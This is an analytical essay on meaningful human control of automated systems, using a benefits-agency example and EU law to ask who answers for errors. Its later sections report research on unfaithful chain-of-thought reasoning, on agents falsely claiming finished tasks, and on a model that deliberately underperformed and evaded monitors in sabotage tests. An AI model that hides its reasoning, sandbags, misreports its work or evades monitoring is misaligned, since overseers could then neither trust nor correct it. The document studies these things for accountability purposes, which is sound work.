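To satisfy the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, two things: what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. If different people understand each of these but no one understands both, there is a responsibility gap. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for how they use it, while the commanders accept this but overestimate what the weapon can do.

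Design A can easily divide understanding in this way. The company may know that its system confuses people with the same surname, while the caseworker knows that she will have to answer for mistakes but believes the system is accurate. Design B has the same problem unless the director, who has accepted the duty to answer for mistakes, also learns how the system works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar criticism of Mark Roorda, who argued that NATO's targeting procedures can keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control. A commander may not understand a weapon even if the procedure requires him to.

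### Control from outside the loop

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be in the loop without having control. She may influence one step but not the steps that matter more, or she may lack the means to respond properly, like the caseworker in design A. In both cases tracking suffers in the same way, because a morally relevant fact could change without changing what she does.

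In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) note that a driver required to monitor an automated car, for example, may be nominally in control even though the task exceeds her cognitive abilities. They think she is less to blame for an accident if she had no fair opportunity to do what others expected of her.

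A human doesn't have to be in the loop either. Tracking requires the system to follow human reasons, but these can come from designers, programmers or legislators instead of the operator, so people disagree about whose reasons count. People can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if road planners give such cars their own lanes.

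The reasons a system tracks also do not have to be good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They argue that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants, and that she is clearly guilty. But this example is hard to reconcile with their requirement that systems respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, since the reasons against killing civilians are surely relevant to the attack.

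### Proximal and distal reasons

A single action usually has several reasons behind it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe a car that steers right. The driver wants to leave the motorway, but she also wants to go home, get to bed early and do well at work the next day. The wish to leave the motorway is a proximal reason, close to the action and fairly simple. Her plans for the evening and for her career are more distal reasons, which are broader and further removed in time. They place laws and social norms still further along this scale. Reasons are proximal or distal only relative to one another, so the intention to steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater is a proximal reason even if the command takes 14 minutes to arrive.

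They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla using its "autopilot" feature hit a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons and would have slowed if he had braked. It did not respond to his more distal reason, to arrive safely. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry. The car also failed to detect that he was in no position to take over, although it could have been designed to slow down and stop when he ignored its warnings.

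Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control. They illustrate this with a car that responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, John wants to drive past an accident because he is tired. The car takes over, pulls in and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his wish to get home.

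The rule is only an example, and it would be a poor general policy. A government's plan to cut spending is more distal than a caseworker's reason for not leaving a particular family without food, but that doesn't make it more important. The scale can show that two reasons conflict, but somebody still has to decide which should prevail.

The distinction also helps explain what people can miss when they approve decisions one at a time. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a sensible reason, such as a full diary, for each meeting it declines. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. The agent has followed her proximal reasons while neglecting a distal one, her commitment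 to her students. Even if she had approved each refusal separately, she might not have noticed the pattern. Baum and colleagues argue that people need to set out their distal reasons before the agent starts work, then inspect what it did and revise their instructions.

### A tracking test for the benefits agency

An inspector could use the "if it were otherwise" conditions to test a system. Suppose the agency's published policy gives people extra time to return forms if their partner died in the past three months. The inspector copies the file of a claimant who returned a form ten days late, and changes the copy only to record that her husband died last month. The system should stop payment in the original case but not in the copy. If it stops payment in both, it has failed to track a reason the agency itself says matters.

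The inspector can then look for the cause. The system may never receive records of deaths, so it can't track that fact. Or it may receive them but have no rule that uses them, so it has the fact but doesn't respond to the reason.

She can also keep the file the same and change the policy. If the agency extends the period from three months to six, a widow whose husband died four months ago should now get extra time. Baum and colleagues use a similar criterion, under which an agent tracks its instructions if its behaviour changes when the instructions change. The inspector can also change something that should make no difference, such as the claimant's surname, and check that the decision stays the same.

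In design A, she should test the caseworkers too. She could put both versions of the file among their ordinary work without telling them. If the software proposes to stop payment in both cases but a caseworker notices the death and rejects the proposal, the caseworker and the software together pass. If this happens in 150 out of 200 pairs, somebody has to decide whether 75 per cent is good enough, because that can't be determined from statistics alone.

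The test is limited to facts that someone thinks of changing, and it won't help a widow if the agency never learned of her bereavement. The agency's stated reasons may also be bad. If its policy made no allowance for bereavement, the system could pass while treating widows harshly. Researchers are developing related tests for other systems. *CARE Drive* (2026), for example, proposes a framework for evaluating whether vision-language models, which process images and text, respond to human reasons when they make driving decisions.

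### The thermostat objection

Wood thinks the tracking condition demands too much. He sets his office thermostat to 72°F (about 22°C), and it adjusts the heating and cooling. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. Wood has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't respond to that reason. He still clearly controls the thermostat.

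Wood imagines a smart thermostat to answer the possible objection that an ordinary one is too simple to count as autonomous. It senses how warm he feels and learns to keep him comfortable. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and his colleague suffers. Wood maintains that he still controls the thermostat, even if he can change its settings only in the early morning, and that he failed in his duty to his colleague, perhaps because he forgot. He adds that international law does not require weapons to track reasons.

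Defenders of tracking can reply that the condition applies to more than the device. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the human operators in the system whose behaviour should follow moral reasons. *Meaningful human control* (2021) states the condition for a "human-AI system", and Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, count drivers, policymakers and traffic regulations as parts of a driving system. On this reading, Wood and his thermostat together have to track the reason. They do so if he would normally remember a sick visitor and turn up the heating, even if he forgets once, because guidance control requires a response only in a fair range of cases.

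This answers the simple thermostat example, but Wood's reading is understandable, because when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that current autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition, they point mainly to what the machines cannot do, such as follow the reasoning that the law of war requires. If the condition covers the whole arrangement, Wood's own precautions can help satisfy it. For example, launching his anti-tank weapon at night makes the attack respond to the reason for sparing farm vehicles, much as separate lanes protect cyclists.

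A real disagreement remains over reasons that arise later. Suppose Wood can change the thermostat only in the morning, and his colleague calls at noon to say he is coming. Wood now has a reason to raise the temperature but can't act on it. By his own account he still controls the thermostat, even though he and the thermostat together can no longer respond to his reason. The tracking account describes this situation better, and the difference matters more for a benefits system that runs for years than for a weapon that switches itself off after an hour. Like the drunk driver, Wood might still be responsible for the cold room despite having lost control, since he may have been careless to choose a thermostat he couldn't adjust later.

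The reply also has a weakness, because almost any system tracks reasons if you count enough people as part of it. Robodebt's defenders could say that Australia as a whole responded to the reasons against the scheme, since a court eventually ruled it unlawful, but by then it had been running for years. Anyone who relies on the wider arrangement therefore has to specify who or what responds to each reason, and show that the response comes in time to prevent the harm. If the benefits agency's software can't take account of a bereavement, someone who can must see the file before the payment stops.

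## What does tracking reasons contribute to assigning responsibility?

A tracking test can show that the benefits agency's software ignores bereavements, but a widow who lost her income also wants to know who should answer for it. Some writers think tracking can help identify that person. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want designers to work out whose reasons a system follows, because this helps determine who controls it. Calvert and colleagues (2018), whom Veluwenkamp quotes, go further in a paper on lorries that drive in convoy. In their view, drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it responds fully to their intentions.

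### Influence from anywhere in the chain

A more modest version of this idea is easier to defend. If a system's behaviour would change with the director's reasons but not with the caseworker's, the director is a candidate for responsibility, even if the caseworker handled the file last. Veluwenkamp sees the appeal of connecting a person to an outcome without requiring a direct causal link. This approach lets an inspector look for candidates among legislators, designers and managers as well as the people who work directly with the system.

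Tracking can also detect influence that Douer and Meyer's measure misses. For example, the director in design B always has a share of zero under their measure, but a tracking test changes her rules, so it can show whether they made a difference.

Veluwenkamp distinguishes the worry that nobody is responsible for a harm from the worry that somebody is but we can't tell who, perhaps because many people helped to build the system. Tracking helps mainly with the second. It identifies only candidates, because people who influenced the system may have done so carefully, and it can miss people who were negligent in having no influence.

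### Who stopped the family's payment?

Suppose the agency stops a family's payment because a tax record shows wages they never declared. The wages belong to a stranger with a similar name. The inspector has a working copy of the software, and she changes one thing at a time to see which change would have kept the payment going.

| Change that saves the payment | Candidate in design A | Candidate in design B |
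|---|---|---|
| Adding an employer's letter to the file | Caseworker | None, since nobody reads the file |
| Giving caseworkers half an hour per file | Manager who set their workload | None, since there are no caseworkers |
| Requiring two matching records instead of one | Whoever wrote the agency's rule | Director |
| Raising the software's threshold for treating two names as one person | Supplier | Supplier |
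| None of these | Nobody so far | Nobody so far |

The caseworker is the hardest to test because the inspector can't rerun a person from the same starting point and has to rely on hidden test files. Suppose caseworkers notice the employer's letter and reject the software's proposal in 6 of 200 test files when they have five minutes per file, but in 160 of 200 when they have half an hour. Their judgement then affects the outcome only if they have time to use it, so the inspector should question the manager who set the time limit.

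In design B, people influence a decision mainly through rules and settings. The inspector can change these and run the software again, provided the agency has kept the old versions. This makes candidates for responsibility easier to find than in design A. If the threshold is the problem, the supplier is a candidate. The director must explain the error whatever the test shows, because she accepted that duty in advance.

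The test may also identify nobody, because a decision may follow nobody's reasons. For example, the software might have learned from old cases to associate frequent house moves with hidden income, although nobody chose this pattern and no rule or setting affects it. But somebody released the software without knowing what it had learned, and somebody else agreed to use it.

Changing one thing at a time can miss people who were responsible. Suppose the family had also returned a form late, and the agency's rules stop payment for that too. Correcting only the name match would not save the payment, and neither would relaxing only the rule on late forms, so the inspector might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. She has to change both together to find out that either was enough to stop the payment.

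### From influence to blame

Parliament sets the income limit above which a family loses its benefit, and the software follows that limit. The family might have kept its payment under a higher limit, but that is hardly a reason to blame legislators for a confusion between two names. To establish blame as well as influence, the inspector needs the tracing condition, which requires that someone understood, or could have understood, both the system and their own responsibility for its effects.

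The tracking result is the same in the following three cases, since a higher threshold than the supplier's would have saved the payment in each, but the blame differs. If the supplier knew from its own tests that the software often confused common surnames, and hid the results, the blame traces to the supplier. If it reported the results and the director kept the threshold anyway, much of the blame moves to her. If careful tests by both had found nothing, perhaps neither is to blame.

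Kozlovski (2025) discusses a case in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* in which tracing fails for the person who made the decision. Herbert, a fictional personnel executive, rejects an applicant because an accredited hiring system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to believe it isn't and can't see how it reached its recommendation. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not directly to blame for the discrimination. Herbert is only relaying the system's recommendation. He can't explain the discrimination, and we can't infer anything about his values from it.

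Appointing someone to be responsible does not satisfy the tracing condition either. Kozlovski makes this point about the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, where arbitrarily picking the safety driver or an engineer would not have been enough. The responsible person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility. Likewise, naming the director in design B makes it clear who must answer, but she can fairly be blamed only if she could understand the test results and stop the system.

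### Reasons that everyone shares

Veluwenkamp doubts that tracking can tell us who is responsible, because he holds that systems should track normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action, and many moral theories hold that these are the same for everyone. A man may have a reason to visit a woman because she is his mother, and only he and his siblings have that reason. But if the reason is that a visit would make her happy, anyone who could make her equally happy has it too. Philosophers call this second kind of reason agent-neutral. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

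The reason not to take income from a family that qualifies for it seems to be of this sort. The caseworker, the director and the supplier all have this reason, so finding out whether the software responds to it doesn't help the inspector determine which of them is responsible.

Veluwenkamp describes three responses. Defenders of tracking could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many moral theories. They could instead say that systems should track motivating reasons, which belong to particular people because they are states of mind. But theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which concern good reasons, would then no longer support the tracking condition. Veluwenkamp prefers the third response, which is to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. Tracking would then only require a system to respond to the right reasons and facts, no matter whose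 reasons they are.

Baum and colleagues reply that people have reasons because of their roles. A supervisor has a duty to her own students that a stranger lacks, even if the duty ultimately rests on something everyone has reason to value. Because of their roles, the agency's caseworker has a reason to read the file, the director has a reason to limit errors, and the supplier has a reason to test how the software matches names. The inspector can ask which of these reasons the arrangement failed to track.

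This reply works where the roles are clear and fair, and Baum and colleagues accept that it applies only when someone has a suitable role. But who is responsible then depends mostly on how the roles are defined. If the agency's job description makes caseworkers responsible for the accuracy of every decision, they will count as responsible under a role-based analysis, however little time they have. An organisation could build a moral crumple zone in this way and then cite the analysis as proof that the caseworkers were responsible.

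Veluwenkamp is probably right that tracking should not determine blame by itself. But his argument is weaker against the inspector's test, because she doesn't need to find moral reasons that belong to only one person. She changes a rule that the director signed or a threshold that the supplier chose. Each came from a particular party, even if the moral reasons for choosing well apply to everyone. The test provides evidence for tracing, which settles who is to blame.

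### When reasons allow more than one choice

Kozlovski raises a different problem. The reasons bearing on two options may make neither one better, but not make them equally good either. In an example he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but it would be odd to say that they have exactly the same value. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

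Claims that are hard to rank make tracking harder to test. Suppose the agency has money for one hardship grant and two families apply, one with a disabled child and the other about to lose its home. An extra £5 of debt should decide the matter if their claims are exactly equal, but not if the claims are merely hard to rank. An inspector who adds £5 to one file and sees no change in the recommendation might therefore wrongly conclude that the system ignores debt.

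Designers could avoid this by giving every reason a numerical weight. Kozlovski suspects that the weights would often be artificial, because there may be no unit for comparing, say, justice with deterrence. He objects to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of proximal and distal reasons on the same grounds, if the scale is meant to assign each reason a value.

Tracing responsibility to a person also becomes harder. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons would have supported giving it to another just as well. If the doctor explains that the chosen patient is younger, she has given a reason for the choice but has not shown why it outweighs the reasons for choosing the other patient. This makes it harder for her to justify the choice or regard it as her own. Kozlovski thinks blame is less affected, because we can still check that nobody acted on a clearly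 bad reason.

Kozlovski suggests that systems could flag such cases for a person to decide. Designers could also settle on one reasonable interpretation of a vague standard, or let people create a new reason for an option by committing to it, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes. He leaves open which of these would work. Flagging would help little if most cases were undetermined.

The best reply is that a person can answer for a choice without proving it was the only right one. The director could publish a rule that imminent homelessness takes priority whenever two claims are hard to rank. A family that loses out can ask why she chose that rule, and she can defend it as one of several reasonable ones. Her responsibility may be clearer than usual, because the reasons did not force her to choose it. If the software acquired its tie-breaking rule in training and nobody chose it, the family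 has no such person to ask.

The case of the family with the stranger's wages is simpler. They qualified for support under the agency's own rules, so the agency could not excuse the mistake by saying that the reasons were difficult to weigh.

### Instructions for an AI agent

In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the AI agent that turned away a research leader's students forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people who each asked for it and have a plausible reason to read it. After half a dozen emails, the confidential work has spread further than the research leader would ever have allowed.

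The agent closely followed the research leader's immediate reasons, which suggests that she controlled what happened, but it ignored her commitment to confidentiality. Tracking therefore gives different answers depending on which reasons the inspector tests.

Baum and colleagues propose what they call anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, its user (the principal, in their terms) writes down a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

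- its purposes, such as keeping collaborations going
- the limits of its authority, such as never sending unpublished work outside the group
- considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as the importance of supervising students
- conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a person

The principal later reviews what the agent did over many actions and revises the agenda. This works only if she can state reasons that allow for exceptions, records of the agent's actions can be checked against the agenda, and revisions reach the agent quickly. Baum and colleagues think that organisations should postpone high-risk uses if current agents cannot meet these conditions.

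The agenda also helps show who should answer when something goes wrong. If the research leader carelessly left out confidentiality, she may be to blame. If she included it and the agent ignored it, the company that provides the agent must answer. An investigator can often tell these cases apart by adding a confidentiality rule to a copy of the agenda and checking whether the agent stops forwarding the manuscript.

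A harm within her area of responsibility may also happen even if she wrote a good agenda and inspected the agent's work properly. Baum and colleagues argue that she must still answer for it, although she is not to blame. They call this strict moral answerability, a term from co-author Maximilian Kiener. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person cannot be answerable for a harm if she had no opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that she could have responded to them earlier, by taking precautions against harms of that kind.

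This is a good fit for the director in design B, who also acts mainly in advance. It gives the family someone to question even if nobody was at fault. But accountability includes facing consequences as well as giving answers, and Baum and colleagues leave compensation and liability to be settled separately. Their account also assumes one person in charge of one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it can cover cases where several people share oversight or the principal is an institution, as would often be true of a benefits agency.

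They also acknowledge that an agenda and regular inspections could become a ritual that creates an illusion of control. A tracking test offers some protection, because if changing the agenda does not change what the agent does, the agenda is not controlling the agent.

### Joint responsibility

Looking for one responsible party may be a mistake. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, describes a drone strike that several people carry out together. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study the drone's video and confirm the report, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each person is responsible for their own action and, jointly with the others, morally responsible for the man's death, because they acted together towards a shared end and relied on one another to achieve it.

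By a tracking test, the strike depended on all of them. The man would have lived if the analysts had judged that he was a farmer or the operator had refused to fire. The test cannot divide the responsibility among them, and on Miller's view it doesn't need to. Baum and colleagues likewise reject the idea that giving one person more responsibility leaves less for everyone else. A principal and a provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

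Joint responsibility can still leave a victim with nobody to ask if each person refers her to the others. Miller's distinction between moral and institutional responsibility helps address this problem. The members of the drone crew may be jointly responsible morally, while their armed forces' rules make the commander alone institutionally responsible for the strike because of his role. An agency can similarly require one director to answer to the family without claiming that she alone caused the error.

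Miller's account applies less easily to the agency than to the crew. The supplier's engineers may never have heard of the caseworkers and may just have wanted to finish a product, so it is doubtful that they all shared an end in his sense. Miller still gives priority to a human in the loop. He would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, and he prefers weapons that need a person's decision to fire wherever they can do the job. Where they can't, he thinks weapons that fire by themselves but that a person can override may be acceptable under strict conditions.

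### Tracking a reason and recording it

The inspector can't learn which reasons a system tracks just by reading the reasons it records. A mechanical thermostat responds to the temperature without recording it, and the agency's software could print "undeclared income" on every letter, regardless of why it stopped the payment.

A decision log can show which data the software received, which version of the rules it used and when the caseworker approved the result. This is strong evidence if the log is complete and nobody could alter it. It might prove that the caseworker spent four seconds on the file and never opened the page with the employer's letter, but not what she was thinking or which of the recorded data determined the software's result.

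The source of the log also matters. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the computer system showed they had not. An inspector should therefore prefer records from a separate system to an agent's own account.

A stated justification shows which reason the agency is prepared to defend, and a tribunal can decide whether that reason is lawful and supported by the facts. A justification can be good even if it played no part in the original decision, but it then shows only that the agency could have stopped the payment properly. The family may also want to know whether the agency did stop it properly.

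Reasons written after a decision need care because they may be rationalisations. Suppose the caseworker took four seconds to approve stopping the family's payment, and the family appeals. She now opens the file for the first time, sees that they once returned a form late, and writes that she stopped the payment for that reason. The form was late and the rules may allow her to stop payment for it, so the explanation looks sound. But it is a rationalisation, because she did not know about the form when she made the decision. She may believe her explanation, because she assumes she must have had a good reason.

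A note the caseworker wrote before approving the stop would be better evidence, but it could still be a stock phrase. The inspector can check the note against the log to see whether the caseworker had opened the relevant page. The inspector can also add similar files, some with late forms and some without, to the caseworker's pile and see whether the caseworker's decisions differ.

Such a counterfactual test is the most direct evidence of what a decision depends on, but it does not show that the decision *should* depend on it. A system that reliably stopped payments to people with foreign surnames, for example, would show a clear dependence on surname. The test also works only if the copy matches the system that made the decision. If the supplier has updated the software since the family lost its income, the inspector is testing a different system.

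Kozlovski notes that an explanation of complex software can also mislead if it picks out one variable, because the system may use hundreds or thousands that each make only a small difference. Engineers sometimes build a second model to explain the system, but its explanations may be plausible without being true.

### How faithful is the reasoning that language models write?

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. This looks like a record of the model's reasons. Researchers can check it with a tracking test. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

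*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports results from Chen and colleagues (2025), who gave models six kinds of hints. When a hint had changed its answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The chains of thought that did not mention the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so length is not a sign that an explanation is honest.

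Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and run. He used 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hints, and ran the models 41,832 times. Hints influenced 10,276 answers. Models' rates of acknowledging these hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) or played on a model's tendency to agree with the user (53.9 per cent).

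Whether a reader learns about the hint also depends on which text she sees. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise its influence but systematically leave it out of their answers. The answers may also omit it because they are shorter. Either way, a claimant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

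These percentages are less exact than they look. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the hints that invited agreement with the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict. His higher figures therefore do not establish that models have become more candid since Chen and colleagues' study.

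*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions whether the hint test measures the right thing, arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Its experiments used small models of roughly three to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The general point is reasonable, because an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe steps that helped produce the answer. But an omission can be serious when someone has to account for a decision. If a letter accurately describes a family's income but doesn't mention that their surname affected the result, it leaves out the most important fact.

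Newer models may make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its GPT-6 Astra model, states that Astra has lower "monitorability" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect what the model is doing from its chain of thought. Astra can better control what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

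In some of OpenAI's tests, Astra deliberately performed badly without its monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI had largely told the model to evade monitoring in these tests, so the results show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Even so, OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

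Astra may therefore cause fewer incidents than its predecessor while making the remaining ones harder to explain. An agency that uses a language model to assess claims should not treat the model's written reasons as proof of why it stopped a payment. If the model cites undeclared wages, the inspector can remove the wage record from a copy of the file and run the model again. If it still proposes stopping the payment, either another reason was also enough or the wages did not affect the decision. She would have to remove the other possible reasons as well to find out which.

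## Who answers under current law?

An inspector may work out whose rule or threshold cost the family its income, but the family can force that party to answer only if the law gives the family a claim. Many of the relevant laws require human involvement without settling who is liable when the human makes a mistake. Others put responsibility on whoever controls the whole system. The clearest example is Britain's law on self-driving vehicles, which is not yet fully in force.

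### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses it. If the benefits agency is in an EU country, it is the deployer under both designs, and the company that supplied the software is the provider. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III of the Act, these include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or withdraw them.

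Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. They don't have to approve every decision, because oversight only has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Design B could therefore comply if someone monitors the system and can reverse its decisions or switch it off.

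The Act does require individual approval for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who checked the match. An investigator would therefore know who confirmed it, but the Act doesn't specify what each person must answer for if the match was wrong.

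Article 12 requires other high-risk systems to automatically log events that help people spot risks and monitor the system. It does not expressly require a record of which pages a caseworker opened or how long she spent on them. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If a family appeals a year later, the logs may already have been deleted.

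Under Article 26, the agency, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and tell claimants that the system is helping to decide their cases. Design A would probably breach the duty to provide support, since a caseworker with 90 cases a day can't check most of them properly. The agency, not the caseworker, would be in breach, which gives her some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone.

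Providers and deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The fines don't go to the family. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

Article 86 gives the family a right to ask the agency for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers any decision that significantly affects someone and is based on a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when a caseworker has approved the decision. The family therefore knows whom to ask under either design, but the article does not require the agency to identify who within it was at fault.

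### Most of these duties have not started

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

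The Commission wanted the starting date to depend on whether technical standards and compliance tools were ready. The Council and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cuatrecasas adds that a system must comply fully if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Older systems without such changes can therefore remain exempt for longer, and the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. An agency that installs its software in 2026 might run it for years before Article 14 applies.

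The start date of Article 86 is less certain. It belongs to a different chapter from the postponed duties, and the original Act made it apply from August 2026. But it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the Omnibus delayed the classification rules. A family that relied on it in December 2026 would probably have to argue that it already applied.

At least two duties already apply, but neither determines who must answer for a wrong decision. Data Protection Report notes that providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, so the agency should already be teaching caseworkers what the software can and can't do. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the EU has not deferred the transparency duties of providers whose systems interact directly with people.

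### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, already binds the agency. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards.

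Design B falls under Article 22, since nobody reviews the family's case before the payment stops. A benefits agency could hardly rely on contract or consent, so the director could introduce design B only if a law authorised automated decisions of this kind and provided safeguards. The legislators who passed that law would then share responsibility for the choice.

Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, people can give their side of the story, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Unlike the caseworker in design A, who examines 90 undisputed cases a day, this reviewer examines one disputed case after hearing from the person affected, so she is more likely to find out about a stranger's wages.

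Design A avoids Article 22 only if the caseworker has real influence on the decision. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require her to have the authority and competence to change it. An organisation that asks staff to routinely apply the software's output cannot claim that a human was involved.

The European Court of Justice dealt with a more difficult arrangement in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

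If the court had accepted this, nobody would have owed her an explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The bank could have replied that its staff made the decision and that it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but could have replied that it hadn't decided anything. The court closed this gap by ruling that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan.

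The judgment moves responsibility from the last person in the chain towards the company that calculated the score. It therefore rebuts the excuse that a system only makes recommendations, at least where two organisations are involved. SCHUFA used people's data for its own purposes, whereas some suppliers only run software on the agency's instructions. In that case, the agency would have to answer for the software as well as for its caseworkers.

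The court did not set a percentage for "strongly". A caseworker who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations may be relying on the software too much, or she may have checked every file and found that the software was usually right. Her approval rate alone doesn't show which is true, but test files hidden among her cases could.

In February 2025 the court added a duty to explain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough. It suggested that showing her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. This resembles the inspector's tracking test, except that the person affected would receive the findings.

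Under the GDPR, responsibility lies mainly with the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The caseworker is not the controller. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 22. People can also claim compensation for financial and other harm, unless the controller proves that it was in no way responsible.

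Article 22 does not help much if a caseworker examines the file carefully and still gets it wrong. The decision is then no longer solely automated, and the article doesn't assign responsibility for her mistake. If the error comes from a stranger's wages in the file, the family can invoke the controller's duty to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. If the facts are right but the caseworker misjudges them, the family would mostly have to rely on national rules for appealing official decisions.

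### Defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products.

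Suppose a hospital buys software that recommends drug doses. The software recommends ten times the right dose, a nurse approves it, and the patient suffers kidney damage. If the software was defective, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation, even if the nurse should have noticed the error before approving the dose. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them to settle that.

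The manufacturer could still argue that the software wasn't defective because a nurse was supposed to check every dose. But courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and the directive's preamble gives a machine operator's lack of concentration as an example of foreseeable behaviour. A manufacturer that knows how often busy staff approve recommendations without reading them would struggle to present the nurse as a reliable safeguard.

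The directive also ties liability to control. A manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable if an update makes the product defective, or if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one.

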